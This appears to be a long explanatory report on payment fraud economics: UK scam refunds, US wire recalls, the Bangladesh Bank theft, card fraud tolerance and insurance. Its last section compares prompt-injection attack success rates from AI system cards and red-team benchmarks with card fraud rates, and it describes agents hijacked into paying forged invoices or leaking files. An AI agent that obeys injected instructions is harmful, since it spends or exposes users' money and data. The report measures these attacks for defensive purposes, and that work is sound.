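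Investment scams explain part of the difference. Victims can take an average of 18 months to report them, so many of the claims banks closed in 2025 concerned payments made before the refund rule began. Frontier Economics avoided this problem by dating scams to the day of payment and counting only those reported within six months. It also adjusted for a regular summer peak. It estimated that losses fell by £73 million a year but could not tell whether long-running investment scams had fallen, because many victims had not yet reported them. For this reason, UK Finance objects that data based on payment dates alone are incomplete.

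Late reports are a less convincing explanation for 2026. Cases rose by 25 percent in the first half, and about 69 percent of them were purchase scams, in which the victim pays for goods or services that never arrive. Most people notice a missing parcel sooner than a false investment. Frontier Economics had already found that the number of payments to scammers rose again in the spring and summer of 2025, mainly in lower-value scams.

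Some evidence suggests that the refund rule caused the earlier fall. Losses dropped from £181 to £116 per £1 million sent (about 1.8 to 1.2 basis points), so a decline in payments does not explain the fall. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut that rate by 52 to 94 percent, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23 percent. One firm said the prospect of paying refunds had led its chief executive to review its fraud controls.

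However, firms with unusually high fraud rates in one period often have lower rates in the next, even if no rule changes. The refund requirement also applied to the whole market at once, so there was no comparison group. Interviews with banks make a real effect more plausible, but they cannot show how much of the 21 percent was due to the rule.

Some fraud may also have moved to payments that the rule does not cover. Losses on international APP fraud rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. The consumer group Which? (2026) also reports sharp growth in scams that use transfers between accounts at the same bank, which the scheme does not cover either. Frontier Economics estimated banks' extra costs, excluding refunds, at £44 million to £56 million a year, less than the £73 million fall in fraud. After allowing for scams not yet reported and counting all the growth in international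 fraud as a cost of the policy, it estimated a net result between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year.

### Do refunds make customers careless?

Customers have less reason to check who they are paying if their bank will cover the loss, a problem called moral hazard. A refund scheme could also attract false claims, for example from someone who sends £2,000 to a friend's account, reports a scam and shares the refund with the friend.

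There is little sign so far that UK customers are being careless or making false claims. The regulator found that banks rejected 3 percent of claims for lack of care over the first 18 months, and 2 percent in the first quarter of 2026. According to Frontier Economics, banks rejected 0.5 percent of claims by value because they had confirmed that the customer was lying.

These numbers are limited evidence of how customers behave, because they measure what banks could prove. A low rejection rate could mean that customers are careful and honest, or that banks find it easier to pay. Banks told Frontier Economics that the caution test was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless, and a few suspected that false claims had increased.

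In addition, only 24 percent of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, and a refund cannot make people careless if they do not expect one. Awareness may grow, so the first year is not a very strong test of the long-term effect.

Evidence from before the mandatory rule also doesn't support the objection. Many large banks had joined a voluntary refund code, and in 2023 its members refunded 68 percent of their customers' losses, compared with 17 percent at other firms. If refunds caused much carelessness, members should have had more fraud, but average losses on payments covered by the code were just over a quarter of those on other payments. Members probably also had better fraud controls and different customers, so this does not prove that refunds are harmless, but any carelessness they caused was too small to outweigh those differences.

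Moral hazard seems more likely in some scams than in others. The Leeds customer thought she was rescuing her savings and probably never thought about a refund. Someone buying a suspiciously cheap phone from a stranger has more time to consider the risk. Purchase scams cost about £690 each in the first half of 2026, so a £100 excess would leave a typical victim with only about 14 percent of the loss but still give buyers some reason to be careful.

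### Buying time before the payment is final

The best time to stop an irreversible payment is before it leaves the bank. The bank can show a warning, ask questions, or hold the payment while staff call the customer. Since October 2024, British law has let banks delay a payment for up to four business days when they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer. Previously, the money had to arrive by the end of the next business day.

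A delay gives the customer time to think or talk to someone else, away from the caller's pressure. Banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often had to speak directly to customers before they would reconsider. In the example, an employee could explain that the bank never asks customers to move money to a safe account. A generic on-screen warning would be less likely to work, since the caller had already explained one away.

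Whether a hold is worthwhile depends on how well the bank chooses which payments to hold. Suppose it holds 1,000 payments of £2,300, of which 3 percent are fraudulent, and the delay stops 40 percent of the frauds. The bank prevents 12 frauds worth £27,600 in total, but 970 genuine customers have to wait. The holds are worthwhile if waiting costs each of those customers less than about £28. If only 0.3 percent of the payments were fraudulent, that limit would fall below £3. Some British banks have therefore moved from holding payments above a fixed amount to scoring the type of scam, the payment and the customer.

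The receiving bank can also hold suspicious money before the mule moves it on. A hold does not depend on persuading the victim, and it keeps the money where a recall can recover it. British firms reported fewer measures against such onward transfers than against the first payment.

There are few good measurements of what delays achieve. One firm in the evaluation introduced holds along with new scoring models, clearer name-check messages and more warnings, and its losses were about 50 percent lower than it had forecast. That difference reflects all the changes together and depends on how accurate the forecast was. The burden on honest customers is also uncertain, although the number of Faster Payments continued to grow after the refund rule began.

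## How often can a fraudulent bank wire be recalled?

Businesses often make large payments by wire, a single transfer between bank accounts. An FBI team that helps victims of fraudulent transfers got banks to freeze 58 percent of the money in the cases it took up in 2025. The recovery rate for all fraudulent wires is probably much lower, because the team takes only some cases and victims do not get back everything that banks freeze.

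### A forged invoice, hour by hour

Suppose a furniture maker owes a supplier $123,000. A criminal who has been reading the supplier's email sends the furniture maker a copy of the invoice with a new account number, and the bookkeeper wires the money there. This kind of fraud is called business email compromise. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints of it to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), with an average loss of $123,000.

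US law on business wires comes from Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. New York's version is in the New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025). Under these rules, the company has fewer options as the payment progresses.

| Time | Where the money is | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 10:00 | The company's bank has the order but has not accepted it | Cancel, if the bank has a reasonable opportunity to act |
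| 10:20 | At an intermediary bank | Cancel only if its own bank agrees and also cancels the order it sent on |
| 11:00 | In the criminal's account | Ask for a recall, which the receiving bank can refuse |
| 15:00 | $80,000 has gone to a second bank | Recall at most $43,000 from the first account |
| Wednesday, 14:00 | The first account is empty | Ask the banks and the FBI to trace the money |

At 10:20 the banks may still be able to stop the payment. Many banks send international wires through the messaging network Swift, which offers a stop-and-recall service described in its *Stop payments in flight and recall the funds quickly*. The sending bank enters a request in Swift's payment tracker. The network then halts the payment and alerts the bank holding it, which can return the money. More than 100 institutions use the service.

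By 11:00 the receiving bank has accepted the payment, and New York law allows a cancellation only if the order was unauthorized or the sender mistakenly paid twice, paid too much, or paid someone who was not entitled to the money. Paying a forged invoice seems to fit the last case, but the receiving bank still has to agree.

The bank has reason to hesitate, because its customer may claim to have earned the money and could sue if the bank takes it back wrongly. The law therefore normally makes the sender cover any loss and legal fees that the cancellation causes. For the same reason, the FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* tells victims to request a letter of indemnity, a promise to cover such costs, along with the recall.

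In this example, the company learns of the fraud on Wednesday afternoon, 28 hours after the payment, when the real supplier asks why the invoice is unpaid. Citibank advises customers in this position to report "fraud," not "potential fraud," because banks will not act on a mere possibility.

### Who bears the loss on a business wire?

If the money does not come back, the furniture maker will probably bear the loss, because its own bookkeeper authorized the payment. It might bear the loss even if a hacker had broken into its online banking and sent the wire. Under the New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025), an unauthorized order counts as the customer's if the two had agreed on a commercially reasonable security procedure and the bank proves that it followed the procedure in good faith. The customer can avoid the loss by proving that the thief did not get in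 through its staff, its systems or information it controlled.

Whether a procedure is reasonable depends partly on the size and frequency of the customer's usual payments. A password alone might be enough for a company that sends a few small wires a year, but not for one that sends millions of dollars a week. A customer who turns down a reasonable procedure and agrees in writing to use a weaker one is generally bound by the resulting payments. The customer must object to a payment within a year of being notified of it, according to Public.Law's *Preclusion of Objection to Debit of Customer’s Account*.

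Under *Misdescription of Beneficiary*, a section of Minnesota's version of Article 4A published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, a receiving bank can rely on the account number alone if it does not know that the name and number refer to different people. The company therefore may not be able to hold the receiving bank responsible just because the invoice named the supplier and the account belonged to someone else.

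A federal appeals court considered a similar case in March 2025. Studco, a building materials manufacturer, had sent payments to an account at 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union after receiving an email forged to look like a supplier's. A lower court held the credit union liable for about $550,000, according to Bloomberg Law's *Credit Union’s $550,000 Fraud Judgment Reversed by Appeals Court* (2025). The appeals court reversed the judgment because the credit union did not have actual knowledge of the mismatch, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Fourth Circuit Holds UCC Article 4A Requires Beneficiary Bank's Actual Knowledge* (2025).

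This rule gives a receiving bank little reason to compare names, because a bank that never checks is unlikely to know of a mismatch.

### Recall deadlines in Europe

Euro transfers within the Single Euro Payments Area (SEPA) have a standard recall procedure. The European Payments Council's *SEPA Credit Transfer Scheme Rulebook 2025* (2024) gives the sending bank 10 banking days to recall a duplicate payment or one caused by a technical error, and 13 months to recall a fraudulent one. The sending bank can send only one recall per payment, and the receiving bank then has 15 banking days to answer. The same deadlines apply to instant transfers, according to the European Payments Council's *Clarification Paper on SCT and SCT Inst Scheme Rulebooks* (2025).

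Even if the money is still in the account, the receiving bank may not be free to return it. National law and the bank's contract with the customer determine whether it can debit the account immediately or first needs the customer's permission. If the customer does not reply within the 15 days, the bank must refuse the recall, so a criminal can defeat some recalls by ignoring the bank's messages.

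The European Payments Council's *Guidance On Reason Codes For SCT R-transactions* (2024) lists the other grounds for refusal, which include a closed account, a legal obstacle and a balance too small to cover the full amount. It suggests that the sender then contact the recipient directly, which is reasonable after a typing error but unlikely to help when the recipient is a fraudster.

A payment made on a forged invoice may also be hard to classify. The fraud category clearly covers a payment that a hacker sent, but a bank might decide that it doesn't cover one the customer approved. The customer could then ask for a different procedure, a "request for recall by the originator," which is also available for 13 months but returns the money only if the recipient consents.

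Customers bear most of the loss when recalls fail. The EBA and ECB report that customers in the EEA bore about 85 percent of credit transfer fraud losses in 2024, compared with 38 percent for cards.

### What the FBI manages to freeze

The FBI's Recovery Asset Team, set up in 2018, contacts banks for victims who have filed a complaint with IC3, a process it calls the Financial Fraud Kill Chain. For a domestic payment, the team asks the receiving bank to freeze the account. If the team knows where the money went next, it can ask the second bank too. For international payments, it works with foreign police and with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

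The table shows the team's results for 2025. The international amount at risk is the published total minus the domestic amount.

| Destination | Cases | Money at risk | Money frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| International | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

These cases are a small and probably favorable selection. The team contacts a domestic bank only if a case meets its criteria, and the FBI's *International Kill Chain Process* requires a complete complaint that meets "established thresholds." Neither document gives the thresholds. In 2019, an international wire qualified only if it was worth at least $50,000, it was no more than 72 hours old, and the victim's bank had already sent a recall, according to the American Land Title Association's *Hit by Wire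 Transfer Fraud?* (2019).

The team acted on fewer than one in six complaints about business email compromise, even if all 3,900 of its cases are counted as that type. The actual share was lower, because a growing number of its cases involve tech support scams and account takeovers. The complaints it did not act on may have come too late or lacked bank details, and their recovery rate was probably lower than that of the team's cases.

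The share frozen seems to have fallen. The accounting firm Schneider Downs cites FBI testimony that the team had a 74 percent success rate in fiscal year 2021, when it handled 1,726 cases. The team now takes more than twice as many cases and their mix has changed, so the decline does not necessarily mean banks have become less cooperative. In an account takeover, a criminal may send 50 or more payments at once to accounts at several banks, and each bank has to act before its share of the money moves on.

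### Frozen money is not yet returned money

A freeze stops the account holder from spending the money, but the victim still has to get it back. FinCEN (2026) reports that its program for money sent abroad has stopped $1.8 billion since 2015 and recovered a little over $1 billion. Between January 20, 2025 and mid-April 2026, it stopped $268.2 million and recovered $157.3 million, or 59 percent of the amount stopped. Some of the rest may still be on its way back to victims, but the share recovered since 2015 is similar, so delay probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

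If victims got back 59 percent of the international money that the FBI team froze, they would recover about 30 percent of what was at risk in those cases. This is a rough estimate because the two agencies do not count exactly the same cases. For reimbursable scam claims in the UK, mostly over instant payments, the figure was 16 percent.

Returning a wire can take time because the receiving account may hold money from several victims, and the bank cannot simply return the balance to whoever complains first. In one FBI example, a home buyer in Missouri wired over $1.3 million in March 2025 to a criminal posing as a title company. When the bank froze the account, it also found wires from other victims. The account's owner was a scam victim too, whom the criminals had told to send $1 million to Hong Kong.

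The freeze also helped a month later, when a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account, so it asked the sending bank to check the payment, and the sending bank recalled it. Federal prosecutors then went to court to recover $6.7 million through forfeiture.

### How quickly do the chances fall?

FinCEN says it is most likely to stop or recover a wire if the victim reports it to law enforcement within 72 hours. Citibank warns that the chances drop sharply after 24 to 48 hours. Both are rules of thumb, given without recovery rates. The FBI and FinCEN do not break down their published results by the time since payment, so we cannot say how much the furniture maker lost by taking 28 hours instead of two.

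Delay matters mainly because it gives criminals time to move the money, but sometimes they are slow to move it. In August 2025, a couple of home buyers wired over $449,000 to a criminal impersonating their attorneys. The real attorneys tried to contact the receiving bank, without success. When the FBI team asked for a freeze, the bank replied that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

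### The Bangladesh Bank theft

In February 2016, hackers broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its Swift connection to send 35 payment orders, totaling about $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the central bank kept a dollar account.

| Payments | Amount | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 30 orders that the New York Fed did not carry out | $850 million | The money never left the account |
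| 1 payment to Sri Lanka | $20 million | Banks returned all of it |
| 4 payments to Manila | $81 million | About $15 million came back later in 2016 |

About 89 percent of the money never left New York, partly by luck. The bank branch in Manila was on Jupiter Street, and "Jupiter" was also a name on a US sanctions list. The match reportedly helped trigger a review of the remaining payment orders.

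The Sri Lankan payment got further, but a bank handling the transfer queried it because the thieves had written "Fandation" instead of "Foundation" in the payee's name. The money went back before the payee could spend it.

The thieves already had accounts in Manila under false names. They had sent the orders on a Thursday night, at the start of the Bangladeshi weekend, and disabled the printer that would have shown Bangladesh Bank's staff the payments. By the time the bank understood what had happened, it was the weekend in New York. Its stop requests went to the Manila bank on Monday, a public holiday in the Philippines. On Tuesday most of the money left the accounts. It passed through a remittance company to casinos, which Philippine money-laundering law did not then cover, and much of it disappeared there. The $15 million that was recovered came from a casino promoter, who handed it over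 during the investigation.

Bangladesh Bank recovered the Sri Lankan payment because a bank along the way became suspicious while it could still hold the money. It lost most of the Manila money. Its own detection time does not explain the difference, since it was equally slow to notice both. Fast detection by the victim helps only if some institution still has the money and is able and willing to freeze it. Each onward transfer adds another institution to contact, perhaps in another country, and once the money becomes cash, casino chips or cryptocurrency, there may be no bank that can freeze it.

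If an AI agent is hijacked into paying a forged invoice late on a Friday, criminals could get the same head start, because nobody may check the account until Monday. The FBI advises businesses to confirm any change in payment details with the intended recipient before they pay. For an agent's payments, this confirmation would have to happen outside the messages the agent reads, such as through a phone call by a person, because the attacker may have written those messages.

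## Is reversal what makes small card losses tolerable?

A bank can usually take back a payment made with a stolen card number, while a customer who sends a transfer to a criminal often gets nothing back. This difference may help explain why cardholders put up with card fraud, but it doesn't explain why merchants do, since they usually lose the money when a bank reverses an online purchase.

### Why a shop accepts some fraud

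Patrick McKenzie, a finance writer who has worked at the payment company Stripe, argues that the optimal amount of fraud is above zero because, at some point, preventing one more fraud costs more in lost sales than the fraud would. A shop could prevent nearly all fraud by vetting each customer as carefully as it would vet a new accountant, but it would then sell very little. Even asking for a billing address, which helps to catch thieves, makes the checkout form longer, and longer forms nearly always lose sales.

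That point depends on the seller's profit margin. Suppose an extra check on 10,000 orders of $100 each would stop 20 frauds and cause 50 genuine customers to abandon their orders. Each fraud costs the seller what it paid for the goods, and each lost sale costs it the profit. The figures below are invented.

| Seller | Profit per sale | Saved by stopping 20 frauds | Profit lost on 50 sales | Worth adding the check? |
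|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game consoles | $5 | $1,900 | $250 | Yes |
| Shoes | $40 | $1,200 | $2,000 | No |
| Software | $90 | $200 | $4,500 | No |

This is the same trade-off as the issuer's approval threshold. If *g* is the profit margin and *p* the probability of fraud, an order is worth accepting when (1 − *p*)*g* > *p*(1 − *g*), which simplifies to *p* < *g*. By this rule, a software company with a 90 percent margin would accept an order that was 89 percent likely to be fraudulent. In practice, chargeback fees and Visa's limits on disputes would make the company set a much lower cutoff.

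McKenzie attributes the $50 limit on a US credit cardholder's liability for fraud to Regulation E, but it comes from Regulation Z. The error does not affect his argument that merchants treat fraud as a business expense, like rent, and do not expect to get the money back.

Reversal may still help by making disputes cheap to settle. In *Fraud levels are a policy choice*, a 2024 commentary on his essay, McKenzie imagines a shop suing over a typical $80 order and spending $100,000 in legal fees over 18 months. Chargebacks settle such disputes without a court, so even a merchant that loses the $80 avoids the much larger cost of a lawsuit.

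### What one party can expect to lose

The expected cost of fraud to one party, such as the cardholder, is

*V* × *f* × *u* × *b*

where *V* is the value of the payments, *f* the fraud rate by value, *u* the share of the fraud that nobody recovers, and *b* the share of the remaining loss that this party bears. The table starts with invented figures and changes one factor at a time.

| Case | *V* | *f* | *u* | *b* | Expected cost |
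|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10,000 | 10 basis points | 80% | 40% | $3.20 |
| Twice the spending | $20,000 | 10 basis points | 80% | 40% | $6.40 |
| Half the fraud rate | $10,000 | 5 basis points | 80% | 40% | $1.60 |
| More money recovered | $10,000 | 10 basis points | 40% | 40% | $1.60 |
| Party bears more of the loss | $10,000 | 10 basis points | 80% | 85% | $6.80 |
| Party bears none of the loss | $10,000 | 10 basis points | 80% | 0% | $0 |

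Halving the unrecovered share of fraud losses, *u*, saves a party as much as halving the fraud rate. Reversal can lower *u* or *b*, the share of the unrecovered loss that the party bears, but only lowering *u* reduces the total loss. A chargeback after the thief has received the goods mostly shifts the loss from the cardholder to the merchant.

The factors also affect each other. An issuer that expects to recover more money can approve riskier payments, which raises *f*. Many small losses and one huge loss can also produce the same average, although a bank would find the huge one much harder to absorb.

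### Fee income and prices

Issuers might tolerate fraud because they earn more from cards than they lose to it. The Federal Reserve publishes 2023 figures for both earnings and losses on US debit and prepaid cards, but the two figures cover slightly different payments.

| Figure | Coverage | Basis points |
|---|---|---|
| Interchange income | Payments subject to the federal fee cap, as reported by the card networks | 47 |
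| Issuers' own fraud losses | All debit and prepaid payments on cards from 166 large issuers | 5.0 |
| Fraud losses of all parties | The same issuers' cards | 17.6 |

Interchange was about nine times the large issuers' own fraud losses. The fraud figures include prepaid cards that are exempt from the fee cap and the interchange figure does not, but those cards made up only about 3 percent of these issuers' payments, so the comparison is still useful.

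Large issuers could have covered all of the fraud losses from interchange. Their costs averaged 12.7 cents per payment, including 2.4 cents for their own fraud losses. If they had also borne the merchants' and cardholders' losses, the average would have risen to about 19 cents, still below the average interchange of 23 cents. These issuers can therefore afford to tolerate fraud even without chargebacks, although chargebacks increase their profits.

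On prepaid cards, however, large issuers lost slightly more to fraud than they earned in interchange. They earned 126 basis points on cards exempt from the interchange cap, which made up nearly all spending on their prepaid cards, and lost 132 basis points to fraud. All parties together lost 313 basis points, and cardholders bore more than half of that.

Even so, the number of prepaid payments in the United States grew by 19.7 percent in 2023. This suggests that a card product can grow without refunding most of its customers' fraud losses. But most of the fraud occurred in a few programs, so the typical prepaid customer may never have encountered it, and some customers may have had no better option.

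Merchants can recover their losses through prices. Their average loss on US debit payments was about 9 basis points, or 7 cents on an $80 order. McKenzie's example of a processing fee, 2.9 percent plus 29 cents, would be $2.61 on the same order. A shop that already allows for the fee in its prices can add a few cents for fraud without most customers noticing. Neither the fraud data nor the fee data include retail prices, so it is hard to tell how much merchants pass on.

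### Small losses are easier to predict

Card frauds are also small and numerous. The EBA and ECB counted about 17 million fraudulent card payments in the EEA in 2024, or one in 6,500 of the 111 billion card payments made. The average card fraud was €76, compared with €2,155 for the 1.2 million credit transfer frauds. Card frauds are smaller partly because cards often have lower spending limits.

An issuer that handles 10 million card payments a month would expect about 1,540 frauds, totalling €117,000, at the average European rate. If the frauds were independent and all of average size, the monthly total would usually stay within about 5 percent of that figure. If the same expected loss came from fraudulent transfers of €2,155 each, there would be only 54 frauds, and the total could easily vary by 27 percent. The issuer can therefore budget for the card losses more accurately, even if it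 recovers none of the money.

This calculation depends on independence. If one stolen database exposed thousands of cards at once, the losses would be much less predictable.

### Comparing cards with credit transfers

Comparing European figures for cards and credit transfers is the best available test of whether reversal matters, because the same authorities collect both. The last two rows are calculated from the published totals.

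| EEA, 2024 | Cards | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud rate by value | 0.033% | 0.001% |
| Reported losses | €1.329 billion | €2.200 billion |
| Share of losses borne by users | 38% | About 85% |
| Users' losses per €10,000 paid | €1.30 | About €0.07 |
| Users' losses per fraudulent payment | About €30 | About €1,600 |

Per euro spent, users lose far more to card fraud than to transfer fraud. The exact ratio is uncertain because the EBA and ECB round the transfer fraud rate to 0.001 percent, so the €0.07 could be between about €0.04 and €0.11. But when fraud does happen, the average user loses about €1,600 on a transfer, over 50 times as much as on a card.

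This fits the idea that people care less about the fraud rate than about what a fraud costs them. However, refunds explain only a small part of the difference between €30 and €1,600, which comes mostly from the size of the payments. If card users had borne 85 percent of the losses and transfer users just 38 percent, the average fraud would still have cost card users only about €66 and transfer users about €720.

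Nor does the comparison show that better refund rights cause people to accept higher fraud rates. Cards and transfers differ in several other ways:

- In over 90 percent of card fraud by value, the criminal issued the payment order, so the cardholder can truthfully deny authorizing it. About three quarters of transfer fraud involved tricking the payer, and the EBA gives such scams as the main reason that users bore so much of the loss.
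- Credit transfers include large business payments, which lower the fraud rate by value. Measured by number of payments, the card rate was about seven times the transfer rate, rather than 33 times.
- Providers apply strong customer authentication (SCA) more often to transfers than to card payments, which the EBA and ECB give as one reason for the low fraud rate on transfers.

Causation could also run the other way. If a payment method has little fraud, lawmakers may see no need for generous refunds.

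The growth of instant transfers, which are hard to reverse, is evidence against the idea that people insist on reversibility. In the 19 EU countries with complete data, the number of instant euro transfers rose by 98 percent between early 2022 and late 2024, while the number of frauds on them rose by 175 percent. The average fraud was €1,332 in late 2024. Many customers may not have known how hard it would be to get their money back, so this is weak evidence that they knowingly accepted the risk.

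Reversal probably makes card fraud more acceptable to cardholders, and it saves everyone the cost of going to court. But the small size of most card frauds seems to matter more, and issuers and merchants find it profitable to tolerate fraud even when nobody recovers money from the thief.

### Insurance for merchants

Merchants can also pay another company to take on the risk of fraud. Riskified's *Annual Report on Form 20-F* for 2025 describes a chargeback guarantee that works much like insurance. Riskified decides which of a merchant's online orders to approve. If an approved order leads to a valid fraud chargeback, Riskified generally credits the merchant with the full value of the order. In return, it charges a percentage of the value of the orders it approves. The percentage depends on the merchant's industry, region and past fraud.

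The guarantee covers only orders that Riskified approved. It has traditionally excluded disputes unrelated to fraud, such as those over goods that never arrived, although Riskified has begun to cover some of these. Riskified may also have to pay for dishonest disputes by real customers, because it often cannot tell them from disputes over stolen cards.

A guarantor also has a reason to be stricter than the merchant would like. Suppose it charges 0.5 percent of each approved order and refunds the full value of any fraud. It would lose money, on average, on orders with more than a 0.5 percent chance of fraud, while a shoe shop with a 40 percent margin would accept much riskier ones. Contracts can reduce this conflict by committing the guarantor to approve a certain share of orders, and Riskified considers such commitments when it sets its price.

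Most merchants absorb their fraud losses, according to McKenzie. Guarantees seem to appeal mainly to larger sellers. Riskified estimates that over 90 percent of its 2025 billings came from merchants with more than $75 million a year in online sales. Taking on other companies' fraud is not an easy way to make money, and Riskified had a net loss of $27.6 million that year on revenue of $344.6 million.

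### Insurance for banks

Banks insure against crime through a financial institution bond. PropertyCasualty360's *Financial Institutions Bonds* (2009) lists the basic cover as employee dishonesty, losses on the bank's premises, losses in transit and counterfeit currency, with optional cover for forgery and securities losses. A PropertyCasualty360 analysis headed "June, 1996" (2009) cites the American Bankers Association's view that employee dishonesty costs more than all other insured risks combined.

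These bonds pay only up to a stated amount and usually cover only direct losses. *Fidelity Bond Coverage*, from the NCUA, the US regulator of credit unions, gives the example of an employee who steals $10,000 through a fictitious loan. The bond covers the $10,000, less a deductible, but not the interest the credit union might have earned on it.

The bond's basic cover does not include stolen customer card numbers, although a bank may be able to add protection against other types of fraud. Even then, a deductible would normally exclude a single card fraud, since the average loss on a fraudulent US debit payment is only $78. A bank therefore pays for most routine card fraud out of its own income. The bond is more useful for a loss too large and rare to budget for, such as an employee stealing millions of dollars.

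## Can a prompt-injection success rate be compared with a card fraud rate?

AI developers test how well their agents resist prompt injection and publish an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. In September 2026, Anthropic reported rates for one model that ranged from 0.07 percent in one test to 57 percent in another. The fraud rate on US debit cards is 17.6 basis points, or 0.176 percent. The two kinds of rate have different denominators, so these figures don't show that the agent is safer than a debit card in the first test or about 300 times as dangerous in the second.

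### Successes per attack and losses per dollar

A card fraud rate measures fraud as a share of all card spending, nearly all of which is legitimate, while an attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeed. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cautions that OpenAI's percentages describe attempts in test environments, not the probability of a breach in real use.

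A card issuer could calculate both numbers for the same fraud model. In the earlier example of one million payments, 1,200 were fraudulent and the model caught 960. The other 240 succeeded, so the attack success rate was 20 percent. The issuer approved about 994,000 payments, so its fraud rate by number was 2.4 basis points. If thieves made ten times as many attempts and the model caught the same share, the attack success rate would still be 20 percent, but the fraud rate would be about ten times as high.

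### Converting one rate into the other

To turn an attack success rate into a loss rate, we also need to know how often agents meet attacks and what a successful attack costs. The expected loss per task is

*e* × *h* × *L* × *u*

where *e* is the chance that the agent meets an attack during the task, *h* the chance that the attack succeeds, *L* the loss if it does, and *u*, as before, the unrecovered share. Dividing the result by the value of the task gives a rate in basis points.

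Suppose a user asks an agent to buy $50 of groceries. If the agent were hijacked, it could spend more than that, and in this example the user would lose $500 and recover none of it. The exposure and success rates below are invented.

| Case | Chance of meeting an attack | Chance it succeeds | Expected loss per task | Loss rate in basis points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare, weak attacks | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | $0.0005 | 0.1 |
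| Common, strong attacks | 1 in 100 | 50% | $2.50 | 500 |

The first rate is far below the 17.6 basis points for US debit cards, and the second is about 28 times as high. An agent that fell for 1 percent of attacks would match the debit card rate if it met an attack in one task out of 57. An agent that fell for half of them would match it if it met an attack in one task out of about 2,800.

### Current test results

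Developers publish these results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and safety tests. The table shows the results for Claude Fable 5.1 from Anthropic's September 2026 system card. A scenario is one simulated task, and the scenario counts show in how many scenarios at least one attack succeeded.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Without injection safeguards | With injection safeguards |
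|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, adaptive attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger adaptive attacker | 200 | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer by its screen, adaptive attacker | 200 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing, attacks developed against an older model | 10 | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The main safeguard is a set of probes that inspect web pages, files and other retrieved content for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In the browsing test, Anthropic added a second check that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack had to get past both.

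Most of the successful coding attacks hijacked an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than Fable 5.1. Anthropic's products send the older model some requests that look like hacking. In the test with the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 answered about 64 percent of requests and accounted for every successful attack, while Fable 5.1 resisted the attack in all 2,826 requests it answered directly. A user whose agent leaked a file would not care which model was responsible, so the combined rate is the relevant one.

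The best available test for comparing companies is a benchmark that the security firm Gray Swan built with AI developers and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It uses attacks from public hacking competitions that were selected because they worked against several models. Each rate below is the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged across scenarios.

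| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Who published the result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

The OpenAI figures come from the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and are based on 1,810 attacks, compared with 1,804 for Anthropic. OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its injection probes. Gemini's result appears in a competitor's report because Google published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models, according to a June 2026 VentureBeat comparison.

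Small differences in this table mean little because the benchmark changes. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported a rate of 2.0 percent for Opus 5 on an earlier version of the benchmark. By September, Anthropic's results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the same model's rate was 4.8 percent.

OpenAI also runs its own tests, in which an AI attacker called GPT-Red writes the malicious instructions. These indirect attacks succeeded 3.77 percent of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21 percent of the time against the next generation, GPT-6 Astra. However, OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, so this test may favor them.

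OpenAI's always-on agents, called dots, did better still. In each of 100 simulated runs, a dot received 334 harmless emails and 166 attacks. None of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. If the attacks were independent, this would suggest a true success rate below about 0.02 percent. Many probably used similar tricks, though, so the true rate could be higher. Human testers did find some ways to hijack dots, usually after a lot of preparation and when the user had given the agent very broad permission.

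Both companies have since released newer models, introduced in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

### Why repeated attempts succeed more often

If each attempt has an independent chance *h* of success, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *h*)^*k*

With a success rate of 1 percent, an attacker has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding within ten attempts and a 63 percent chance within 100.

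In practice, attempts are not independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that model's success rates as 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100. If attempts were independent, the rates would be about 38 percent for ten and over 99 percent for 100. They are lower probably because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are almost impossible, so extra attempts eventually stop helping.

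The success rate also depends on the setting. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, all 200 prompt-injection attempts in a restricted coding environment failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, the success rate without safeguards was 17.8 percent for one attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1 percent.

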